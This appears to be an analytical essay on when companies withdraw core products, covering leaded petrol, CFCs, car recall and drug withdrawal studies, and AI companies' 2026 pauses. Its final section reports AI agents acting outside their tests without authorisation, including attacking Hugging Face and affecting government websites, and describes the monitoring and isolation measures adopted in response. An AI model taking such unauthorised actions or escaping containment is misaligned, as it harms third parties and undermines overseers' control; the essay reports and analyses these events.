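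The companies had also told the public that they had no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent knock, although he had written about the anti-knock effects of alcohol and benzene three years earlier. In September 1925 Howard admitted in a letter to a colleague that petrol blended with benzol, a form of benzene, was at least as good at preventing knock. But lead was cheap and needed only in tiny quantities, so the companies may have sincerely preferred it. They also owned the lead business, and would have had to share any market for alcohol or benzene with many other producers.

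Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in a speech in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech. By 1947, more than 80 percent of petrol sold in the United States and Canada was leaded.

Regulation ended the use of leaded petrol, with help from the car industry. General Motors had introduced leaded petrol, but it and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962. After Congress ordered large cuts in car pollution in 1970, General Motors favoured catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol because lead ruins them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a limit on health grounds in February 1972, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*,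 and issued rules the next year. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but lost in 1976 when the full appeals court reconsidered the case.

The average gallon of American gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams from January 1986, and leaded gasoline was banned completely for road vehicles in January 1996, almost 70 years after Ethyl resumed sales. In those two decades, the average amount of lead in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Ethyl never gave up the American market by choice, so this withdrawal belongs at degree 1.

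### DuPont's promise about CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic gases, which made them popular in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont sold them as Freon and had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. A DuPont vice president told Congress the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

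DuPont nevertheless promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", according to officials quoted in *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The promise did not specify who would judge whether the research was credible or the threat significant. Meanwhile, DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence and helped pay for academic research.

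In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other large companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and American regulators then phased out most CFC sprays. European governments did not, so European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because the United States acted alone. The phase-out also left them with too much factory capacity, which kept prices and profits low for years.

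In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the restrictions to other uses, and DuPont helped organise a trade association to oppose the proposal. Official American estimates of future ozone loss then fell from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, said substitutes were too expensive to compete. The lower estimates gave DuPont a reasonable scientific excuse for stopping. Greenpeace, which campaigned against the company, instead linked the end of the research to the election of President Reagan, after which DuPont expected little political pressure.

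In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists concluded that growing production of CFCs would seriously damage the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont called for worldwide limits. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve production by about the end of the century.

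### Twenty days in March 1988

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March, saying that the company stood by its 1975 commitment but that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. These brought in $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. That was only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

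The New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline, *Additional Dates of Interest*, lists two events in between: the US Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, and an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent. People had expected the ratification, and the treaty required only a 50 percent cut, so the panel's report is the best explanation for the timing. It is also the explanation Heckert gave the senators. The decision does not seem to reflect new leadership either, since *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) found that the same kind of management had been in charge throughout the earlier changes of strategy.

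Profit better explains why DuPont could accept the evidence. Its CFC business was only marginally profitable by the mid-1980s. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs and face less competition because they were difficult to make. But hardly anyone would buy substitutes while cheap CFCs were available.

Whether a substitute is a good investment can depend on whether rivals must also stop selling the original product. In an invented example, a company sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs a year at $1 a kilogram and earns 5 cents on each, or $5 million. A substitute would sell for $6 a kilogram and earn $1. If the company alone stops making CFCs, nearly all its customers go to its rivals. If only 2 percent buy the substitute, it earns $2 million a year. If a treaty stops every producer, the company earns $50 million a year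 even if it loses half its volume.

Smith's chronology has the CFC patents expiring in the 1940s, so DuPont is unlikely to have supported a ban because its patents were running out, as some writers suggest it did. The profit from substitutes cannot explain why DuPont refused on 4 March and agreed on 24 March, because the business case had hardly changed. The company was also taking a risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away and that rivals in Japan and elsewhere were also working on them.

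Rules that bound competitors were probably essential. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA over CFCs, and the settlement required a decision on American production. By the NRDC's account, officials realised that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones barred from using the gases. DuPont had already learned from the spray-can restrictions what that could cost. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas), the head of its Freon division called the treaty the most effective way to control CFC emissions worldwide.

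The decision fits degree 4, because DuPont went beyond what the treaty required but could expect governments to tighten it soon. The withdrawal was also slow: DuPont gave no timetable at first, then aimed for the turn of the century. In January 1990 it testified that moving the deadline up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions about regulation. Governments later set an even earlier deadline for rich countries, the end of 1995.

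### Conditions, substitutes and rivals

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to the company | Most of Boeing's unfilled orders | Ethyl's main business | About 2% of DuPont's revenue |
| Who decided when to stop | Aviation regulators | Ethyl | DuPont, then governments |
| Who decided when to resume | Aviation regulators | Ethyl, after an official report | Did not arise |
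| Substitute the company could sell | A corrected MAX | None it preferred | Costlier gases, after several years |
| Rules for rivals | Grounding covered only the MAX | Local bans on leaded petrol | Treaty covered the main producers |
| Result | Returned after 20 months | Returned after 13 months, banned decades later | Phased out by the end of 1995 |

Only DuPont decided to give up its product permanently before the law required it, and it depended on that product much less than Boeing or Ethyl did on theirs. This fits the history of cigarettes, which were also their makers' main business. But a company that depends on one product may still pause sales, as Ethyl did for 13 months. A pause can be worth the lost sales if it rescues the business, so it is poor evidence that a company would accept a permanent loss.

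A promise to stop is worth much more if someone else decides when its condition has been met. DuPont could keep its 1975 promise without ever stopping, as long as it found the latest research unconvincing, which it did for 13 years. AI companies' promises to stop could have the same weakness. An outside judge can prevent a company from resuming too soon. Boeing would have returned the MAX to service months earlier if it had been free to choose. But an outside judge may still act late, as the FAA did when it let the MAX fly after the first crash.

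The test for resuming sales also has to match the danger. The FAA could check whether new software prevented the failure that had caused the crashes, but the lead committee had only a few months to look for harm that might take decades to appear. A more useful rule would have been to suspend sales if long-term studies found lead in people's blood above a set limit. That would have required regular measurements by someone independent of Ethyl, which the committee requested but did not get.

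A substitute makes withdrawal more likely only if the company can make money from it. Ethyl did not abandon lead even though alcohol and benzene blends were available, but DuPont became willing to abandon CFCs because it could sell expensive new refrigerants. Boeing's best substitute for the MAX was the same aircraft with better software, so the company had a strong reason to repair the MAX and almost none to withdraw it.

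Competition gave DuPont a much better reason to delay than it gave Boeing. Airbus did not sell a plane with the same fault as the MAX, so a halt by Boeing would not simply have moved passengers from one dangerous aircraft to another. Pressure from Airbus instead pushed Boeing to develop the MAX quickly and keep it cheap for airlines to adopt. If DuPont had stopped selling CFCs, European producers could have supplied the same gas to many of its customers. DuPont reversed its position once a treaty had largely removed that problem.

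Rules that bind every producer have a drawback, because the companies with the most to gain help write them. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. Some of the substitutes DuPont later sold, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. About twenty years later, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* describes, DuPont supported phasing those out too, and by then it was again developing replacements to sell.

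## What large samples of recalls show

Most recalls are unlike the famous cases. In a typical car recall of recent years, the manufacturer acted without an official investigation and called in tens of thousands of vehicles. Researchers have compiled records of thousands of car recalls and several hundred drug withdrawals. These records can help establish who usually acts first and how long it takes, but they contain very little about companies that never act.

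### Who starts car recalls

By the GAO's count, NHTSA investigations influenced about 23 percent of safety-defect recalls from 2000 to 2009. NHTSA (2026) has since published yearly counts up to 2025. The table adds them up for vehicles recalled over safety defects. It leaves out tyres, child seats and other equipment, as well as vehicles recalled only for breaking a technical standard.

| Years | Recalls | Influenced by NHTSA | Share of recalls | Share of recalled vehicles |
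|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 2,286 | 570 | 25% | 61% |
| 2010–2014 | 2,748 | 646 | 24% | 33% |
| 2015–2019 | 3,654 | 281 | 8% | 48% |
| 2020–2024 | 3,651 | 129 | 4% | 31% |
| 2025 | 649 | 86 | 13% | 59% |

Manufacturers start the great majority of recalls, but NHTSA influences many of the large recalls. Over the whole period, the recalls it influenced covered about 128,000 vehicles on average, compared with about 26,000 for the others.

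The share of recalls influenced by NHTSA fell sharply after 2014, the year of GM's ignition-switch recall. The scandal may have frightened carmakers into acting sooner, or NHTSA may have pursued fewer cases, and the counts fit either explanation.

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, found a similar pattern in recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Compared with recalls that manufacturers started, those the government started tended to be larger and to involve less hazardous defects, older models and financially weak companies. Manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls. In one version of the analysis, the link with size held for Ford, Chrysler and Toyota but not for GM, Honda or Nissan. The official label for who started a recall also doesn't show whether a manufacturer acted after a private call from the agency.

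In *Supplemental Materials for Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, they explain the pattern with a version of the decision rule. A company recalls a model only if the expected repair bill is no larger than the damages it expects to avoid:

*r* × *G* ≤ *q* × *p*

Here *r* is the cost of repairing one car, *G* the share of owners who respond, *p* the chance that a car fails dangerously, and *q* the chance that the company will still be solvent when victims file claims. The harm from one failure is set to 1.

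Shavell's point about companies that cannot pay also applies to recalls, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one car in 1,000 will fail and each failure does $100,000 of harm, so the expected damages are $100 a car. A repair costs $150 and 60 percent of owners come in for it, so a recall costs an average of $90 a car. A financially secure company would recall the model, but a company with a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt would not, because it expects to pay only $80 a car in damages.

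The model also explains why the government would start the *less* hazardous recalls. An agency with a small budget gains little by investigating the most dangerous cars, because their manufacturers already have good reason to recall them. It does better to investigate faults that manufacturers would rather not fix. But the model assumes that a solvent company compensates every victim in full, and courts fall far short of ensuring that.

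### Free recalls and pre-emptive ones

A recall that NHTSA did not influence may still be an attempt to get in before NHTSA. Çolak and Bray, in a 2016 working paper called *Why do automakers initiate recalls?*, tackled this by treating recalls as a game between carmakers and the agency. According to Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, they searched the text of complaints to NHTSA for signs of defects, then related those signs to the recalls that followed. Singh (2021), in *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, built a similar model. It works in two steps:

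1. Estimate from past cases how likely NHTSA is to demand a recall in given circumstances, such as a certain number of complaints.
2. Estimate how the carmaker's own decision depends on those circumstances *and* on the likelihood that NHTSA will act.

If carmakers respond only to the danger and the cost, NHTSA's likely behaviour should make no difference to recalls in the second step. If, for equally serious faults, they recall more often when NHTSA is more likely to act, the extra recalls are pre-emptive.

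In an invented example, two groups of faults are equally dangerous and equally expensive to repair. In the first group, NHTSA would act on 5 percent of the faults, and carmakers recall 30 percent. In the second, NHTSA would act on 25 percent, and carmakers recall 40 percent. A 20-point rise in the chance of NHTSA action therefore raises the recall rate by 10 points. At that rate, carmakers would presumably recall 27.5 percent of faults if there were no chance of NHTSA acting. About 12 or 13 of every 40 recalls in the second group are therefore pre-emptive, and the rest would have happened anyway.

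Real faults don't fall into such neat groups. A serious defect makes both the carmaker and NHTSA more likely to act, which can look as if one is anticipating the other when each is responding to the danger. Singh tries to adjust for this, including for information that both of them have but researchers can't see, but the result depends on that adjustment being right.

Singh applied the model to 891 recall decisions at 23 car brands from 2003 to 2016 and found that carmakers act in anticipation of the regulator. Some recalls that appear voluntary therefore belong at degree 4 on the scale of compulsion. But the study excludes faults in parts from outside suppliers, which accounted for 66 percent of recalls.

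The threat may have been fairly weak in those years. Singh cites a 2015 official audit that found NHTSA ignored 90 percent of consumer complaints to concentrate on certain kinds of incident. The agency's head said that year it had seven to nine people to look through 77,000 complaints.

Other recalls in the "uninfluenced" group belong at degree 3. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) examines how press coverage affects voluntary recalls, which it defines as those made without the safety agency's intervention. Harbert College of Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that both the amount and the tone of the news influence managers' decisions. Bad news has more effect than good news, and high ratings for a company's cars reduce the pressure.

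Singh also reports that each additional $417,014 a carmaker spends on lobbying goes with one fewer voluntary recall. This is hard to believe. The carmakers in the sample spent about $670,000 a quarter on average, which by this estimate would prevent 1.6 recalls, more than the 1.1 they made. In the raw data, companies that lobbied more also made more recalls. Singh's estimate comes from a model that uses political donations near companies' headquarters and factories to predict their lobbying, so it is reliable only if those donations have no other connection with recalls.

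### How long carmakers take

American law requires a carmaker to give NHTSA a dated account of what led to each recall. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy studied these accounts for 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers from 2009 to 2018. On average, manufacturers issued a recall 282 days after they first became aware of the problem. Jaguar was the quickest, with an average of 124 days, and Suzuki the slowest, with 733.

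Recalls that NHTSA had influenced took longer than the others in nine of the ten years. In 2011 they took an average of 776 days, compared with 269 for the others. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy suspect that NHTSA steps in when a company has delayed. That is plausible, but a puzzling fault could also take longer to diagnose and attract more official attention, even if the company hadn't delayed.

Larger recalls also took much longer. Recalls of fewer than 100 vehicles took 125 days on average, and those of more than half a million took 571. This is consistent with companies hesitating when a recall is expensive, but delay could also make some recalls larger, because a fault that stays in production longer ends up in more cars.

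The main weakness of the data is that manufacturers themselves choose the date from which the delay is counted. The researchers compared these dates with 1.6 million complaints to NHTSA and found only 21 recalls with a matching complaint from before the company's stated date. That is reassuring about complaints that reached the government, but much less so about what engineers knew internally. GM's longest delay in the data is 2,581 days, or about seven years, yet the company opened its first inquiry into the ignition switch more than nine years before the recall. Either the data leave out that recall or GM's stated date was at least two years too late.

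An automaker's ranking for recall speed can depend on when the count starts. Eilert and colleagues (2017) measured from the opening of an NHTSA investigation, and Toyota was fastest, at 214 days. Measured from when the company became aware of the problem, Toyota averages 429 days and is one of the slowest.

Eilert and colleagues also found that companies took longer to act on more severe defects, but their sample contained only the 201 recalls that followed an investigation. If a carmaker recalled vehicles with a severe defect at once, NHTSA had no need to investigate, so the case never entered the sample. The severe cases in the sample were probably those where the company had already hesitated, which would reconcile this result with Rupp and Taylor's finding that manufacturers start the more hazardous recalls.

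### Announcing when others have

Car recalls also come in clusters. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied 3,117 recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They assigned 73 percent of the recalls to clusters. The average cluster lasted 34 days, with one leading recall followed by 7.6 others. The share-price penalty was up to 67 percent larger for the leader than for the followers, which gives companies a reason to wait for another company to issue a recall first.

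On these averages, about 265 clusters covered some 25 of the 48 years. About half of all recalls would therefore have fallen inside a cluster even if companies had picked their dates at random, which makes the 73 percent less striking.

*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), a University of Notre Dame article, concludes that companies time their recalls "consciously or unconsciously" and cause unnecessary delays. But this is an inference from dates and share prices, and recalls can cluster for innocent reasons. For example, several carmakers may buy the same faulty part. About 47 percent of the recalls in the Astvansh, Ball and Josefy data involved a supplier, and Takata's faulty airbags led to recalls at 19 carmakers. Even if every follower had deliberately waited 34 days, that would be only about an eighth of the average time to a recall.

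### Managers and directors

How quickly a company recalls a product seems to depend partly on who decides. In an article for The Conversation, George Ball, who made recall decisions at medical device companies before he became an academic, describes an experiment he and two colleagues ran with managers from the industry. The managers were less likely to recall a device if a doctor would probably spot the defect before using it. Those who scored as reflective on a short test recalled much less often than intuitive ones. Ball thinks they may keep asking for more data. Companies that leave these decisions to their most careful people may therefore recall less often, although the choices in the experiment cost nobody any money.

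The makeup of a company's board and its chief executive's pay may also affect recalls. Wowak, Ball and two co-authors (2021) found that medical device companies with women on their boards were quicker to recall devices with life-threatening defects. But companies choose their directors, so the boards with women may have differed in other ways that affect speed. According to Singh's survey of earlier research, Liu, Liu and Luo (2016) found that companies were less likely to offer customers a full remedy if the chief executive received more cash pay. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied how chief executives' stock options relate to how often products have safety problems, not how quickly companies respond to them.

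Ball also mentions a working paper which found that new chief executives at consumer-goods companies tended to announce several recalls soon after taking over, while people could still blame their predecessors. New chief executives also have no earlier decisions of their own to defend.

### Drugs withdrawn after launch

The largest study of drugs is more relevant than the car data because it covers actual withdrawals. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records, medical databases and reference books from around the world. Nearly all the withdrawals they found were between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they looked up the first published report of the harm and the year it was first withdrawn in any country.

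The median gap was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter took eight years or more. Merck kept selling Vioxx for four and a half years after the first strong warning sign, which was somewhat slower than the median for these newer drugs but well within the normal range.

The first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, whose illness may be a coincidence, so the gap does not measure how long companies knowingly sold something dangerous. In 71 percent of withdrawals, such case reports were still the best evidence available. When Merck stopped selling Vioxx, it had unusually good evidence from a randomised trial. Just 27 of the 462 drugs had a randomised trial as their best evidence, and six had a systematic review.

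Reports of harm have appeared sooner after launch in recent decades, but the time from those reports to withdrawal has not consistently shortened for drugs launched after 1960. Any apparent improvement among the newest drugs would be suspect, because data ending in 2013 could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within eight years.

Onakpoya and colleagues do not separate withdrawals by companies from withdrawals by regulators, which is the main weakness of their study for judging whether companies were forced to act. Only 43 of the drugs, about 9 percent, were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. A company that has concluded that its own drug is too dangerous would normally stop selling it everywhere, as Merck did with Vioxx. The low worldwide figure therefore suggests that such decisions were a small minority, though several companies often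 sell the same older drug, and one of them can't withdraw it for the rest. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* describes how some withdrawn drugs even stayed on governments' lists of essential medicines.

### The products that are missing

All these samples contain only recalled or withdrawn products. They omit dangerous products that stayed on sale, which makes companies look better than they are. They also omit products that companies dropped during development because of a bad test, which has the opposite effect.

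Suppose 100 drugs turn out to be dangerous. Their makers abandon ten before launch and quietly drop another 15 soon afterwards, giving business reasons. Thirty leave the market for stated safety reasons, and 45 stay on sale. A study of withdrawals would see only the 30. If those 30 followed the pattern of the real drugs launched after 1960, the study would report a median delay of three years. Counting all 100, the median would be more than eight years, because it would fall among the slowest of the 30. The same 100 drugs also include 25 cases of early action that the study would miss entirely. (The numbers of drugs are invented.)

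Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 drugs because official records gave purely commercial reasons for withdrawing them. Some of these may have been withdrawn over safety, because stated reasons aren't always reliable, as Johnson & Johnson's claim of falling demand for its baby powder suggests. If all 75 were safety withdrawals, the total would rise by 16 percent.

A company that successfully hid a defect would not appear in any data, which leaves a gap that is harder to estimate. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, by Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, starts from the cases of Toyota and GM, which the American regulator caught hiding defects to avoid massive recalls.

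The 2024 review by Astvansh and colleagues confirms how narrow the evidence is. Marketing researchers had concentrated on cars, food and consumer goods, and knew little about recalls of drugs and medical devices. Even for vehicles, they had studied only passenger cars, and none had used the data that regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publish. Nobody had pooled the studies in a meta-analysis to estimate effects more precisely. Two of the review's six tentative generalisations concern what makes a company recall early, such as media coverage, official investigations and rivals' marketing. None of the six concerns how often companies keep selling a product they know is dangerous.

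A better study would start from warning signs. Researchers could list every drug with an alarming trial result in a given year, or every car model with a certain rate of complaints, and follow them all for a decade. The closest existing example is the sample used by Eilert and colleagues, in which 381 NHTSA investigations produced 201 recalls, or roughly one for every two. We can't infer from this how often companies refused to recall a product, because many of the other investigations may have found nothing wrong.

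### How far the evidence supports "rarely"

For products in general, companies often act before a regulator makes them. From 2010 to 2025, carmakers began about 9,560 of 10,702 safety-defect recalls without NHTSA's influence, although the law required them to report known defects and some were trying to prevent an investigation.

These were recalls, and NHTSA's counts do not record whether the company also stopped selling the model. Withdrawals are much less common. The 462 drugs amount to fewer than eight a year worldwide, including those that regulators ordered off the market. This supports the claim that withdrawals are few, but it doesn't establish that companies usually refuse to make them, because nobody knows how many other drugs were equally dangerous.

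These studies offer only indirect statistical evidence about core products, because none of them records how much of a company's profit a product supplied. They do show a fairly consistent pattern with cost. Manufacturers tend to start the cheap recalls themselves, they take more than four times as long over the largest recalls as over the smallest, and NHTSA is involved in a disproportionate share of the large ones. Giving up a core product would normally cost a company more than any of these recalls. If the pattern extends to core products, companies would very rarely give one up without outside pressure.

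That is an extrapolation, though it is consistent with the histories of cigarettes, leaded petrol and the 737 MAX. Vioxx is an exception, and there may be others that attracted less attention because the company stopped selling the product before many people were hurt.

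## What AI companies have pulled or paused

The recall statistics don't cover AI models, and AI companies have a much shorter record. Fewer than ten halts are well documented, and most happened in 2026. Several involved frontier models, which are among the most capable built so far. These are core products because the companies' future plans depend on them.

An AI company can halt one part of its work on a model and carry on with all the others, so a "pause" can mean a lot or very little. In pretraining, the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the company rewards the results it wants. The company also tests the model and often uses it internally before selling it.

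### Products already on sale

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trials with users had gone well. The reversal belongs at degree 3 on the scale of compulsion. OpenAI gave up very little by reversing the update, because the older version was ready to use.

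Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, gave up more. Families had been suing it since October 2024 over harm to children, including the death of a 14-year-old. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, though they could still make videos and stories. This is also degree 3. Fewer than a tenth of its users had said they were under 18. The company therefore gave up a small part of its business that carried much of the legal risk, as Bayer did with garden weedkiller.

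The clearest forced halt came in June 2026, days after Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government imposed export controls on both, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5.

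Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure, but it kept the restrictions on Fable 5 for the time being. This halt is at degree 1.

On the same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to government-approved customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that an executive order earlier that month had described such cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent. Although OpenAI restricted the launch rather than halting it, the case would still count as degree 2.

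### OpenAI's first training pause

According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that AI agents it was testing were attacking another AI company, Hugging Face, and moved to shut them down. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside their test without authorisation.

OpenAI then halted several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It described them on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

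- Immediately after the attack, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited setup fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.
- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Kahn dates this pause to late July.
- It postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until smaller runs had given it more evidence that its models behaved as intended. That run was still on hold on 18 August.
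- In early August, it halted part of its work on an unreleased model called Astra, which it thought might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

OpenAI kept selling its existing models and did not mention any halt to pretraining.

Before resuming, OpenAI isolated its riskier work more thoroughly, tested its defences with simulated attacks and began monitoring more of its training. If the monitoring raises the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about a fifth as much computing as running it.

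These are substantial changes, but OpenAI's announcement included no test results showing how well they worked. Less than five weeks later, another OpenAI model acted outside its test.

The company said the changes had come at "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delay, which probably matters more to a company racing to release the best model.

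OpenAI's partial halt on Astra may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, and it began doing so about four weeks later, in early September. By then it had rated Astra a "critical" cyber risk, the first of its models to receive that rating (Fortune, 2026). It presumably went ahead because it thought its safeguards were now good enough.

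OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We believe the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards". Altman added that the company would act unilaterally in the meantime. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although it said it had stopped the first research runs immediately after the attack.

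Degree 4 fits best. OpenAI had good reason to expect a demand if it did nothing, because Hugging Face could have sued or complained to the authorities, and the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market only a month earlier. The same is true of Astra, although there the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests and nobody outside the company had been harmed.

### The second pause

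On 20 September another OpenAI model acted outside its test without authorisation. On 25 September the company published a technical report on the incident and said that it had again stopped training its most capable models.

Unlike the first pause, this one also stopped "all inference" for the most capable models, according to Micah Carroll, a safety lead at OpenAI. Inference means running a model rather than training it, so OpenAI's own researchers could not use these models. The halt probably did not affect customers, because OpenAI later spoke only of resuming training and internal use.

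The company set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls, and it had to put the system through more simulated attacks.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use. It had tightened security and barred internet access while training frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A ban on internet access is a firmer safeguard than better monitoring because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. It is unclear whether the restart included the large run that had been on hold since the summer.

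The pause lasted 28 days from the announcement and at most 33 days from the incident. Degree 4 is more likely than degree 3, because OpenAI disclosed this incident itself within five days and had already stopped work by then. Degree 3 is also defensible, because OpenAI was under more public pressure than in July. By late September it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which had affected American and Australian government websites.

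### Anthropic's halt in the summer

Anthropic also paused some training that summer, but did not say so until most of it had resumed. On 1 September it published a blog post about incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests. It had disclosed three of these incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, and the UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported another.

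After the incidents, Anthropic stopped letting outside organisations test the cyber abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it also halted reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. By September most reinforcement learning was running again, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

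Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave some security tasks to its pretraining researchers. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. These transfers may have cost Anthropic more than the training halt did. However, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they began in April, so the company can't have started them in response to the incidents it disclosed in July.

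Some people in the industry thought employees had caused both companies' pauses. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. But the same incidents had prompted the letter, so its separate effect is hard to judge. The letter is unlikely to explain OpenAI's first steps, which came immediately after the July attack.

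By mid-August every major AI company had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), yet in early September Nolan counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having revealed a pause. If the others carried on, the outside pressure they all faced was not enough to force any company to stop, which supports placing Anthropic's halt at degree 4 as well. But Anthropic waited weeks to disclose its own pause, and other companies may also have paused without saying so.

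### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed new laws for frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing:

- It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to improve alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as people intend.
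- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

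Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research. Its safety and security staff may use a new model during the 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Parekh noted in *AI* (2026) that Amodei described Anthropic's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The first two measures affect the business at different times. The pretraining delay costs Anthropic no immediate revenue, because a model whose pretraining starts in January would probably not have been ready to sell for months anyway. The release pause could cost the company revenue sooner, because it applies to models that may already be finished. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the pause's aim as letting safety and security measures keep up with development.

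Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also couldn't count on OpenAI, its main rival, to slow down at the same time. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

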